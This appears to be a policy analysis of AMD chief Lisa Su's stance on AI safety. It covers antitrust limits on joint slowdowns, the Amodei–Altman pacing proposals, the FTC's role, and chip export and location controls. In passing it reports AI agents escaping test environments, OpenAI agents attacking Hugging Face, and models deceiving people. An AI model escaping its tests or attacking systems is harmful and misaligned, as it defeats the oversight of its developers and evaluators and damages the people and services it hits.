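A joint agreement to slow down would be riskier still. If the leading developers promised one another not to release stronger models for six months, they would be limiting what customers could buy, however good their reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument from a society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and said this protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers could argue that their case is different, but they would be foolish to rely on winning.

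Encouragement from the White House would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust claims. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which had argued that officials knew of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against such claims if they join certain voluntary agreements sponsored by the government. No report on the Joint Commitment mentions any such protection.

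Su wanted companies to learn from one another about safety while continuing to compete. This carries relatively little legal risk because it need not restrict anyone's output. AMD and Nvidia would face more risk if they agreed to withhold accelerators from developers that failed an audit, because a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. AMD could adopt the same policy alone with much less legal risk, but it would probably lose the sale to Nvidia.

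### Ferguson's double role

Ferguson chairs the FTC, one of the two federal agencies that would decide whether to challenge the companies' meetings under antitrust law. He also opened its investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped from their testing environments. On 4 October Stan expected formal demands within weeks. Ferguson now also helps lead a body whose task is to coordinate with the companies he is investigating, and he was in the room when they signed the Joint Commitment.

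This could make companies less open. A lawyer at OpenAI might reasonably advise colleagues not to tell the Force about a new incident if one of its leaders could use the information against the company. American aviation avoids a similar problem by having NASA collect confidential safety reports from pilots, rather than the agency that can take away their licences. Ferguson could also be tempted to go easy on the companies, because he needs their goodwill if he wants the Force to succeed, and a tough investigation would put it at risk.

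The arrangement may help the Force, which has no powers of its own, because companies may take it more seriously when one of its leaders can compel them to answer questions. Whether this outweighs the conflict depends largely on how Ferguson separates the two jobs, for instance by letting other officials handle incident reports. Nobody has reported any such separation.

The investigation of METR could also weaken the outside evaluation promised in the Joint Commitment. METR is the kind of organisation a developer would naturally consider for that work. If evaluators come to expect an investigation whenever a test goes wrong, some may refuse the work or avoid the most dangerous tests. This risk does not justify exempting evaluators from investigation, since they can be careless too.

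### Results by early December

The Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Stan (2026) then reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force had told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This went further than anything Su was reported to have asked for ten days earlier. It is still unclear what would happen to a laboratory that did not report an incident, unless a member of the Force used the powers of another office.

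The Force's report was not yet due. The 120-day deadline falls on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or about a week and a half later if counted from the charter.

The Joint Commitment is harder to judge. As of early December 2026, there was no known announcement of an auditor appointed under it, a published audit, a joint safety standard or a seventh signatory. The companies may have done some of this privately, as the agreement allows. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that has hired an auditor and told only its directors from one that has done nothing.

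## Su's case that safety does not require slowing down

The Joint Commitment lets companies develop AI as quickly as they like. In September 2026, a few weeks before Su's visit to Taipei, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies are AMD customers, both said the industry should slow down. Su disagreed, and her reply was the closest she came that day to a full argument about safety.

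### What Amodei and Altman had proposed

In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, check on one another, and agree what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. In July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow frontier development if the risks outran human oversight, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*.

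On 12 September Amodei published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared this could outpace people's ability to control it. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

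He used "pacing" to mean that developers should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had, while continuing to train new models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

Altman agreed the same day and set out his own version over the next two.

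| | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| What his company would do alone | Give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's | Do the same, and write a safety case before major training runs |
| What he wanted from other developers | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Safety cases of their own, and shared standards for monitoring |
| What he wanted from governments | Legal room for rivals to discuss pacing, a duty on other developers to admit evaluators, and talks with authoritarian states | A federal safety framework, though OpenAI would not wait for one |
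| What he ruled out | Halting training or technical progress | "Stopping" |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic's evaluators were to get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a planned step is safe enough to take. OpenAI writes one before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman thought earlier safety policies had focused on finished models and paid too little attention to what happens during their development.

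Amodei and Altman differed most over antitrust law. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver so that competitors could talk about slowing down. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

Amodei's rivals Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all endorsed his essay within nine hours, according to a timeline in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella later welcomed "deliberate pacing". The endorsements varied a lot in what they committed anyone to. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the details still needed working out.

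Governments were less keen on slowing AI. Trump called the campaign a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026). European governments said halting AI was not an option, although neither Amodei nor Altman had proposed a halt.

### Su's reply, step by step

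Newtalk gives enough of Su's answer to lay it out as an argument:

1. AI is of great benefit to the world.
2. Any new technology can do harm, and companies have to anticipate it.
3. A company can bring AI to market quickly and make it safe at the same time.
4. Competition is fierce, so companies have to keep innovating as fast as they can.
5. Companies can keep AI safe by cooperating and learning from one another.

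The order is partly a reconstruction, as is the word "so" in the fourth line. Su mentioned the competition and the need for speed together, but she is not reported to have said that one follows from the other.

Su and Altman both want AI to keep advancing and companies to work together on safety. But Altman accepted that pacing means going more slowly than a developer could, while Su wanted companies to innovate as fast as possible. If she meant "as fast as is safe", they hardly disagree. She may instead have meant that safety never has to delay a developer, a much stronger claim that Altman had already rejected for his own company.

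### Benefits and harms

Nobody in this dispute denies that AI is useful. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Su's optimism is a fair reminder that delay harms patients like his father.

But large benefits can also be a reason for caution, because a disaster could destroy them. Suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for fifty years. Waiting one year would give up 2% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than about two percentage points. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, as Mok reports. On that estimate, a year's delay would have to remove about a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile. Hubinger's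 number is a personal guess, and for someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand, even eliminating it would not justify the delay by the same calculation.

Altman made a similar point to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. He said the industry must not take excessive risks or refuse to slow down just because AI's benefits are large, according to Newtalk's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026).

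Su's warning that companies must anticipate harm is also hard to dispute, but it is hard to reconcile with going as fast as possible. Companies anticipate harm partly by studying what went wrong last time, which takes time. If they release a new generation of models before anyone understands the faults of the last one, their engineers will always be working on old problems.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang addressed this three weeks before Su spoke. At a San Francisco conference where Amodei also appeared, he called safety "an engineering problem" and said that companies should build safe places to test their products, Newtalk reported. *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026) reports that he also said speed and safety were not a trade-off, and that a company can simply not release a product it cannot confirm is safe. This is sensible advice, but a company that follows it will sometimes release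 a product late, so Huang's rule allows for the slowing down that he says is unnecessary.

Holding back a product also does nothing about the danger that worries Amodei most, because a model can help build its successor or break out of a test before any customer has used it. Su talked about bringing technology to market, which suggests she was thinking about finished products. Amodei and Altman were at least as concerned about what happens inside the laboratory.

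### When a rival ships a month earlier

Su's claim that a company can be both quick and safe depends on whether safety work uses resources the company also needs for a release.

A developer has finished training a model and plans eight weeks of safety work. Automated tests will take four weeks on 1,000 accelerators. Specialists will then spend two weeks trying to make the model misbehave while engineers fix the problems this exposes. The last two weeks are for checking that the fixes work. A rival then announces that it will release a similar model in week four.

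The developer can speed up the automated tests by running them on more accelerators. With 4,000 accelerators, the tests take one week, assuming the work divides evenly. But specialists cannot check a repair until engineers have made it, however many accelerators the company has.

| Plan | Accelerators for automated tests | Final check | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1,000 | Yes | Week 8 |
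| More chips | 4,000 | Yes | Week 5 |
| More chips, less checking | 4,000 | No | Week 3 |
| The rival | Unknown | No | Week 4 |

Su is right up to a point. With more accelerators, the developer saves three weeks and still does all the same testing. But it has to divert 3,000 accelerators for a week from serving customers or training its next model, and it still finishes a week behind the rival unless it drops the final check.

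Suppose that running the final check would make the developer finish second and lose $50 million in sales, and that the check has a one-in-a-hundred chance of catching a fault that would do $20 billion of damage. The check is worth $200 million on average, so the developer ought to run it. But most of that damage would fall on other people. If the developer expected to pay only a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, the check would be worth just $20 million to the company, and skipping it would save $30 million. Managers who aren't reckless could still skip it if they considered only the company's own finances.

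Real developers face at least some of these pressures. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Any accelerators it moved to extra safety tests would have been taken from other work. AMD and its suppliers could ease this shortage, and to that extent Su's business helps with the problem she was talking about.

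Altman has said that safety takes time. He accepted that pacing AI development would have downsides but said it would be worthwhile to keep people confident in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

The best evidence on whether safety requires slowing down came after Su had left Taipei. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its parameters, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. As one of the richest AI companies in the world, Anthropic has a strong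 commercial reason to do its safety work in parallel if it can, but it decided that it needed to wait.

Safety and speed can still support each other over the longer run. Customers such as banks and hospitals want models they can trust, so a safer product may sell faster. A company that avoids a serious accident also avoids months of repairs and lawsuits. As Su says, a developer can work on both for most of the year, but it may still have to choose between them in the last few weeks before a release.

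### Racing and cooperating at once

Su wanted companies to compete as hard as ever while cooperating on safety. Many industries do something similar. Airlines compete for passengers but warn one another about faulty parts, because a crash at one airline frightens customers of all of them.

Competition becomes a problem when it makes companies careless. Felstead describes this as a collective-action problem. Every developer would be better off if they all took more care, but each one loses by doing so alone. Each may also believe that it is more responsible than its rivals, and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead. If all developers think this way, they will race even if none of them wants to. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed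 its letter, but no laboratory paused.

People inside the companies have made the same complaint. Mok reports that Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He said they were racing towards AI that improves itself. One resignation can't show that a particular safety decision was wrong, but Coxon had worked at both companies and gave up a very well-paid job.

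Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top. If a good safety practice helps one company attract better recruits and customers, its rivals will copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This supports Su's view that competition and safety can go together. But he admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is then running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks the safety gains don't justify this because even the best safety practices are still far from good enough.

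Su could make a strong reply, although no report attributes it to her. If careful developers slow down and careless ones do not, the careless ones will end up with the most powerful models, and the world will have lost time without becoming safer. The Anthropic Institute accepted this in June, when it wrote that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. Many Americans would add that the new leader might be a Chinese company.

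Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how much such a lead would matter. He agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long before it became dangerous to others. Energy, factories and alliances also contribute to a country's power, and he asks why anyone should assume that the winner would control an AI powerful enough to make them irrelevant. A six-week delay is unlikely to decide the balance of power between two large countries, though a two-year delay might.

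The argument about handing over the lead is convincing against one company stopping on its own. It is much weaker against Amodei's proposal that developers slow down together, with outsiders checking. Fierce competition is a reason to bring more companies into such an agreement, but it does not show that they can safely carry on as they are.

On 18 September, T.H. Tung, chairman of the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron, compared the AI race to three sports cars speeding against each other through city streets (Liao, 2026, *AI safety debate heats up*). Tung wanted risk controls without a halt to innovation, which put him close to both Su and Amodei, but his comparison fits Amodei's position better. The drivers could tell one another about every dangerous bend and still hit a pedestrian. They need a speed limit that applies to all three, because no driver who wants to win will brake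 first.

### What kind of cooperation would be enough?

Su asked companies to learn from one another. Sharing information takes little effort, and it would help the developer in the example above. If another company had already found one of the faults and described the repair, the specialists might finish a day or two sooner. But the developer would still release after its rival, so the managers would still save $30 million by skipping the final check, even though they would know more about the danger.

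Shared standards go further, because customers and courts can ask whether a company met them. Hassabis wants an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI, and Altman also favours common standards. If every developer says publicly that a model needs a final check, a company that skips it risks more damage to its reputation, though it may still decide to take that risk.

Requiring every company to undergo an audit would change the outcome of the example. The rival could release in week four only because it had skipped its own final check. If both companies had to spend two weeks on one, the rival would release in week six, and the developer could use the extra chips to do all its testing and release first, in week five. A common rule would let the more careful company compete without reducing its testing, which is close to what Su says she wants, but it would do so by slowing the rival down.

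Companies would find it hard to create such a rule by themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test stops work on it and tells the others, who then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. A formal agreement to do this could break antitrust law. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but the features that make a pause reliable are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop at a certain danger level would be the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near future.

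Some critics suspect the companies' motives for wanting to cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can do much without government backing. Bank supervisors can work among a bank's staff and still be taken seriously because they are there by law. An evaluator at Anthropic who earns a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for a job there.

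Karpf's point about pay is a serious one for any plan that relies on outside checks, including the Joint Commitment. He is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei called on governments to make other developers accept evaluators, and in November he asked for a law with five elements, including a limit on how fast AI may improve AI. He still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

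Su's proposal for voluntary cooperation makes sense as a first step because companies can share a warning the same day, while a law may take years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But her proposal would not be enough to keep AI safe without slowing development, because the kinds of cooperation that remove the pressure to cut corners also require someone to wait.

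### Her earlier statements

Su opposed slowing down before the 2026 debate. At South by Southwest in March 2024, an interviewer asked what responsibility AMD had for AI. She told people worried about it that "the answer is not go slower", PC Gamer reported. Companies had to go faster and experiment, she said, "but do it with a watchful eye". She mentioned the risks of biased training data, wrong answers, and threats to privacy and intellectual property. PC Gamer's writer noted that a company selling the chips stood to gain from this advice.

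She sounded less certain in the summer of 2025, when Wired asked her about the pace of AI. "I don't know. I would bet on humanity being OK," she said, as Fore reported in *AMD’s billionaire CEO says AI is overwhelming right now*. She was talking about whether people could keep up with the technology, and pointed out that people had feared the same thing during the industrial revolution. She also doubted that AI would greatly reduce companies' need for workers, since AMD was still hiring engineers to judge whether its designs were right. Her bet was mostly about work and adaptation, and was not a considered estimate of the chance of human extinction.

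Su, who has three degrees from MIT, gave the university's commencement address in May 2026, according to MIT News. *AMD CEO Lisa Su tells grads they shape the future, not AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that she told graduates AI "can't take responsibility for the outcomes" and that people have to. She said that people, not technology, decide what the future looks like. Hipertextual's June article about AI and problems worth solving drew on the same message. Su's argument is against fatalism, and supporters of slower development could use it just as well as opponents, because if people decide how AI turns out, they can also decide how fast to build it.

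Su has consistently been optimistic, has usually mentioned risk alongside progress, and has never been reported as wanting to slow down. Her emphasis on companies working together is newer. In 2024 she said large companies had a responsibility, and gave examples of things each could do alone, such as checking its own data. By October 2026 she was calling AI an extremely powerful technology that required the leading companies to coordinate, and she welcomed the White House's help in coordinating them.

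Amodei explained why he changed his mind about slowing down. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By 2026, models could deceive people and attack computers, so researchers had something to study and a reason to hurry. Su rejected slowing down when AI still struggled with basic arithmetic, and she rejected it again two and a half years later. The reports from Taipei include no explanation of why the same answer should hold for such different models.

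## Where AMD and other chipmakers stand on government rules

Su named no regulator in Taipei, but she has told politicians elsewhere what she wants from government, and AMD has put its name to a public letter on AI policy. A chipmaker has reason to judge three kinds of government action differently:

- rules on AI models, such as a duty to test a frontier model before release, which fall mainly on the chipmaker's customers
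- rules on chips, such as export controls, location checks and conditions on buyers, which fall on the chipmaker itself
- public support, such as grants for factories or help with electricity supply, which lowers its costs or brings it customers

A company can oppose one kind of government rule and lobby for another, and politicians also distinguish between them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, said that she wanted to rein in AI development, but that whatever people thought of AI regulation generally, she had not met one American who wanted China's military to have American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

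### Why governments reach for the chips

Officials can control AI accelerators more easily than software. Anyone who gets hold of a model's parameters can copy them for almost nothing and send them across the world in hours. Accelerators are physical objects, so officials can count them, find out who bought them and stop a shipment. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them or more. Nvidia and AMD design most of the accelerators on the open market, and TSMC makes nearly all of the ones they design.

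Large projects are also hard to hide. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, as Herrera (2026) reported in *AMD’s Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach*. Two gigawatts is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, enough for a million chips if each accounts for about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and surrounding equipment.

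In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, wanted to use chip sales to promote AI safety. He called Nvidia's chips "an incredibly practical chokepoint", according to *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’* (Gordon, 2023). That July, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release and invest in cybersecurity, among other things. Suleyman proposed that the United States require every buyer of Nvidia chips to sign at least those promises.

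The plan would have turned a voluntary commitment into something close to a licence condition, because a developer that refused to sign would get no chips. Signing would not have shown that a developer's systems were safe, so someone would still have had to check what buyers did and cut off those who broke their commitments. The rule would also have had to cover AMD and every other seller, or buyers who disliked the terms would have gone elsewhere. Inflection had already made the commitments, so the new requirements would have mainly affected its competitors. Nvidia, which had just invested in Inflection, declined to comment.

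Since 2022, Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Nvidia now needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship its AI chips to Chinese customers. In November 2026 the department extended its controls on chips bound for other companies' data centres abroad. The new rule restricts sales in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). These rules cover where a chip goes and who uses it, so a buyer in an approved country can train a dangerous model without breaking them.

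Congress was close to going further in early December. Three measures aimed at China had moved into the annual defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate banking committee, gave the last approval they needed to stay there, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The defence bill had not passed by then, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

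### How a chip can prove where it is

Another of the measures, the Chip Security Act, is meant to catch smugglers. It would require a way to tell whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including inspections, company statements and location checks by "ping".

In a typical ping check, a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to an accelerator chip that should be nearby. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key, which proves its identity, and sends it back. The server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow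 reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause delays.

Scott told the hearing that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. The check would not catch this, because the chips are where they are supposed to be.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits. An operator who knows when an inspector is coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. The same version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which Rehman considers far too slow given how quickly AI is advancing.

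These measures would not revive Suleyman's idea, since they would not require buyers to promise anything about the safety of their models. But reliable records of where accelerators are would help anyone trying to verify a joint slowdown like the one the Anthropic Institute described in June. Inspectors would need to know which data centres to check before they could confirm that a developer had stopped a large training run.

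### AMD's requests to Washington

On 8 May 2025 Su appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on "winning the AI race". Her written statement, Su (2025), *Testimony for the Record*, sets out five national priorities:

1. Move faster, which includes building data centres quickly and supplying them with reliable and affordable energy.
2. Support open ecosystems, in which hardware, software and models from different companies work together.
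3. Build more chip factories and packaging plants in the United States, through "strong public-private partnerships".
4. Invest in education and training, and let in skilled immigrants.
5. Balance national security against the spread of American technology abroad.

Most of this is a request for public support. Su proposed no rules for AI models and did not mention AI safety in the statement. That is partly because the senators had asked about competition for this hearing. Still, she could choose her own priorities to present to a committee that writes technology law, and she did not include model safety.

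Her fifth priority addressed the dispute over the "AI diffusion" rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including friendly countries. Su warned that partners who could not get American products would adopt alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time". She asked for clear and consistent rules. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule the month of the hearing. AMD also faced losses of its own. Two days before the hearing, it had told investors that new limits on sales to China would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue that year.

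Su was more specific at a Washington conference in September 2025. She said AMD's most advanced chips were under export control and "they should be export controlled", according to Axios' *"Massive ten-year" AI boom is just starting, AMD CEO says*. She then disagreed with Dario Amodei, who had just called on the same stage for a ban on chip exports to China. She thought it would be good to get American AI technology "out into the world".

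This is the clearest support for a binding rule in Su's record. She risked little by giving it, because the controls already existed and applied equally to Nvidia. But she said they were right when she could have attacked them, as others in the industry have.

Her case for selling abroad is stronger for some countries than for others. A hospital group in India that builds its systems on AMD's chips and software will probably stay with AMD for years, because switching is expensive. Chinese customers are less likely to stay. Beijing has put up its own obstacles to imports of Nvidia's chips and wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). Chinese developers might use American chips only until domestic ones are good enough.

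AMD and Nvidia had also agreed by then to pay the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The companies paid to get back into the market, so we can infer little from the deal about what either thinks of export controls. The arrangement is closer to a toll than to a security rule, because a payment does not make a chip less useful to a foreign army.

At the same conference, Su called the Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 a "good blueprint". The plan aimed to remove regulations that the administration considered a burden on AI, and it promised help for data centres and exports. It also called for officials to explore location checks on advanced chips. Su's praise was general and did not necessarily extend to every item, but the plan generally favoured fewer rules on models and more public support.

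### "Self-certified" models

The closest thing to "AI should police itself" in AMD's record comes from one of Su's colleagues. AMD held a product conference in San Francisco in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had used an open-weight model from a Chinese company to contain the attack. Open-weight models, often called "open source", have trained parameters that anyone can download and run.

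Su defended open source, saying she thinks it is "a great thing" because it gives people transparency and control. She added that the industry had to "manage all pieces of that" but did not say how.

Vamsi Boppana, who runs AMD's AI business, went further in an interview with Herrera. He said regulatory frameworks might benefit the industry, but he also saw an opportunity for developers to give open models guardrails and "constitutions", written principles that a model is trained to follow. He said these models could then be "self-certified within the open community without other sort of governmental regulations". According to Herrera, AMD's executives pointed to early signs of self-regulation but gave no specifics.

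Self-certification can work when officials are able to enforce the rules. A company that makes toasters for sale in Europe may declare that its own products meet the safety rules, and it usually does so honestly because officials can test a toaster and order a dangerous one off the market. Boppana's version has no such officials. A developer can also certify only the file it publishes. Anyone who downloads that file can retrain the model until the guardrails are gone, and the certificate doesn't cover the altered copy. A community of volunteers might find the bad copies and warn people about them, but it couldn't recall them.

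Boppana said AMD had "certain responsibilities" but that those who create models probably had greater ones. That is reasonable for a company that sells parts, just as a steelmaker is less responsible than a carmaker for a car's brakes. But the comparison becomes weaker the closer AMD gets to designing its customers' systems. At the same event, Su described AMD as working in "lockstep" with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and said it had become much more than an ordinary supplier because it develops software and AI systems with them.

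### The open-weights letter

The day after Su's remarks, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter about open AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), the letter followed a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models, many of the most popular of which are Chinese. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang shared the letter in his first post on X, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

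AMD was not among the first 25 signatories of the letter. The original list, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell but no other large chip designer. AMD signed within the next ten days and appears with Intel in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

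The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers cannot control a model once they have released it, and altered versions are hard to trace. The signatories argue that a ban would be the wrong response, mainly because attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and because more outsiders can look for faults in a model they can download. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

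The argument about defenders is good, and Hugging Face had just provided an example. The test of demonstrated harm is more doubtful. It works for a model that helps people write scam emails, because officials can see the damage and then act. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm would be catastrophic by the time it was demonstrated, and nobody could then withdraw the copies of the model. The letter does not explain which restrictions would be timely and which would be premature.

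The signatories want government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools. Much of that computing would run on chips from companies that signed.

James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. This looked like a clear split between commercial camps, but by August OpenAI and Google had signed, while Anthropic had not. By then almost any large technology company could support the letter, so AMD's signature is weaker evidence about AMD than it would have been on the first day.

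### Nvidia's record on chips

Nvidia is more exposed than AMD to every kind of rule. It sells more accelerators, releases its own AI models, and was the only chipmaker to sign the Joint Commitment.

Nvidia's record on chip controls is the most disputed. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China and an opponent, called Huang "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Huang describes himself differently. In his written evidence to the Senate on 3 December, he says that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job is to comply fully (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also says that America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country, while the world's AI runs on American technology. These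 views are compatible with wanting looser controls than Congress does.

Nvidia seems to have been more positive about location checks in private than its trade association was in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, summed up what Nvidia's people had told him as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's people put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions.

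The association represents many companies, and a check that is easy for Nvidia may be hard for a smaller member. AMD is also a member, as the Russian state news agency Sputnik noted in June when it relayed an NBC report on the bill. Neither company is known to have publicly distanced itself from the claim that tracking might be infeasible.

AMD may also have lobbied directly. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that both companies were pressing the Trump administration to remove or soften the China provisions in the defence bill. Mills writes for Auton AI News, a small site, and no larger outlet is known to have confirmed AMD's part. If the report is right, the lobbying could still be consistent with Su's position a year earlier, when she supported controls on the most advanced chips but opposed a ban. It would show that AMD privately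 pushed for a looser version of that position.

The best test of how a chipmaker polices itself is Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of helping to move Nvidia chips to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that a spokesperson stressed this was voluntary. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its blacklist until November 2026, about 17 months later.

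Nvidia knew that officials were interested in Megaspeed before the voluntary block, because Commerce investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records the month before. House members questioned Huang for 11 hours on 1 December. According to the Republican majority, he could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to it. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China, after earlier denials. Two days later, Huang told senators that "regretfully" he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

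Nvidia has since added a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and a system called Fleet Intelligence that is meant to help detect smuggling. It announced an expansion of its compliance programmes on 30 November, the day before the House interview (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The measures may be good, but Nvidia was not acting entirely voluntarily when it announced them so close to a congressional inquiry.

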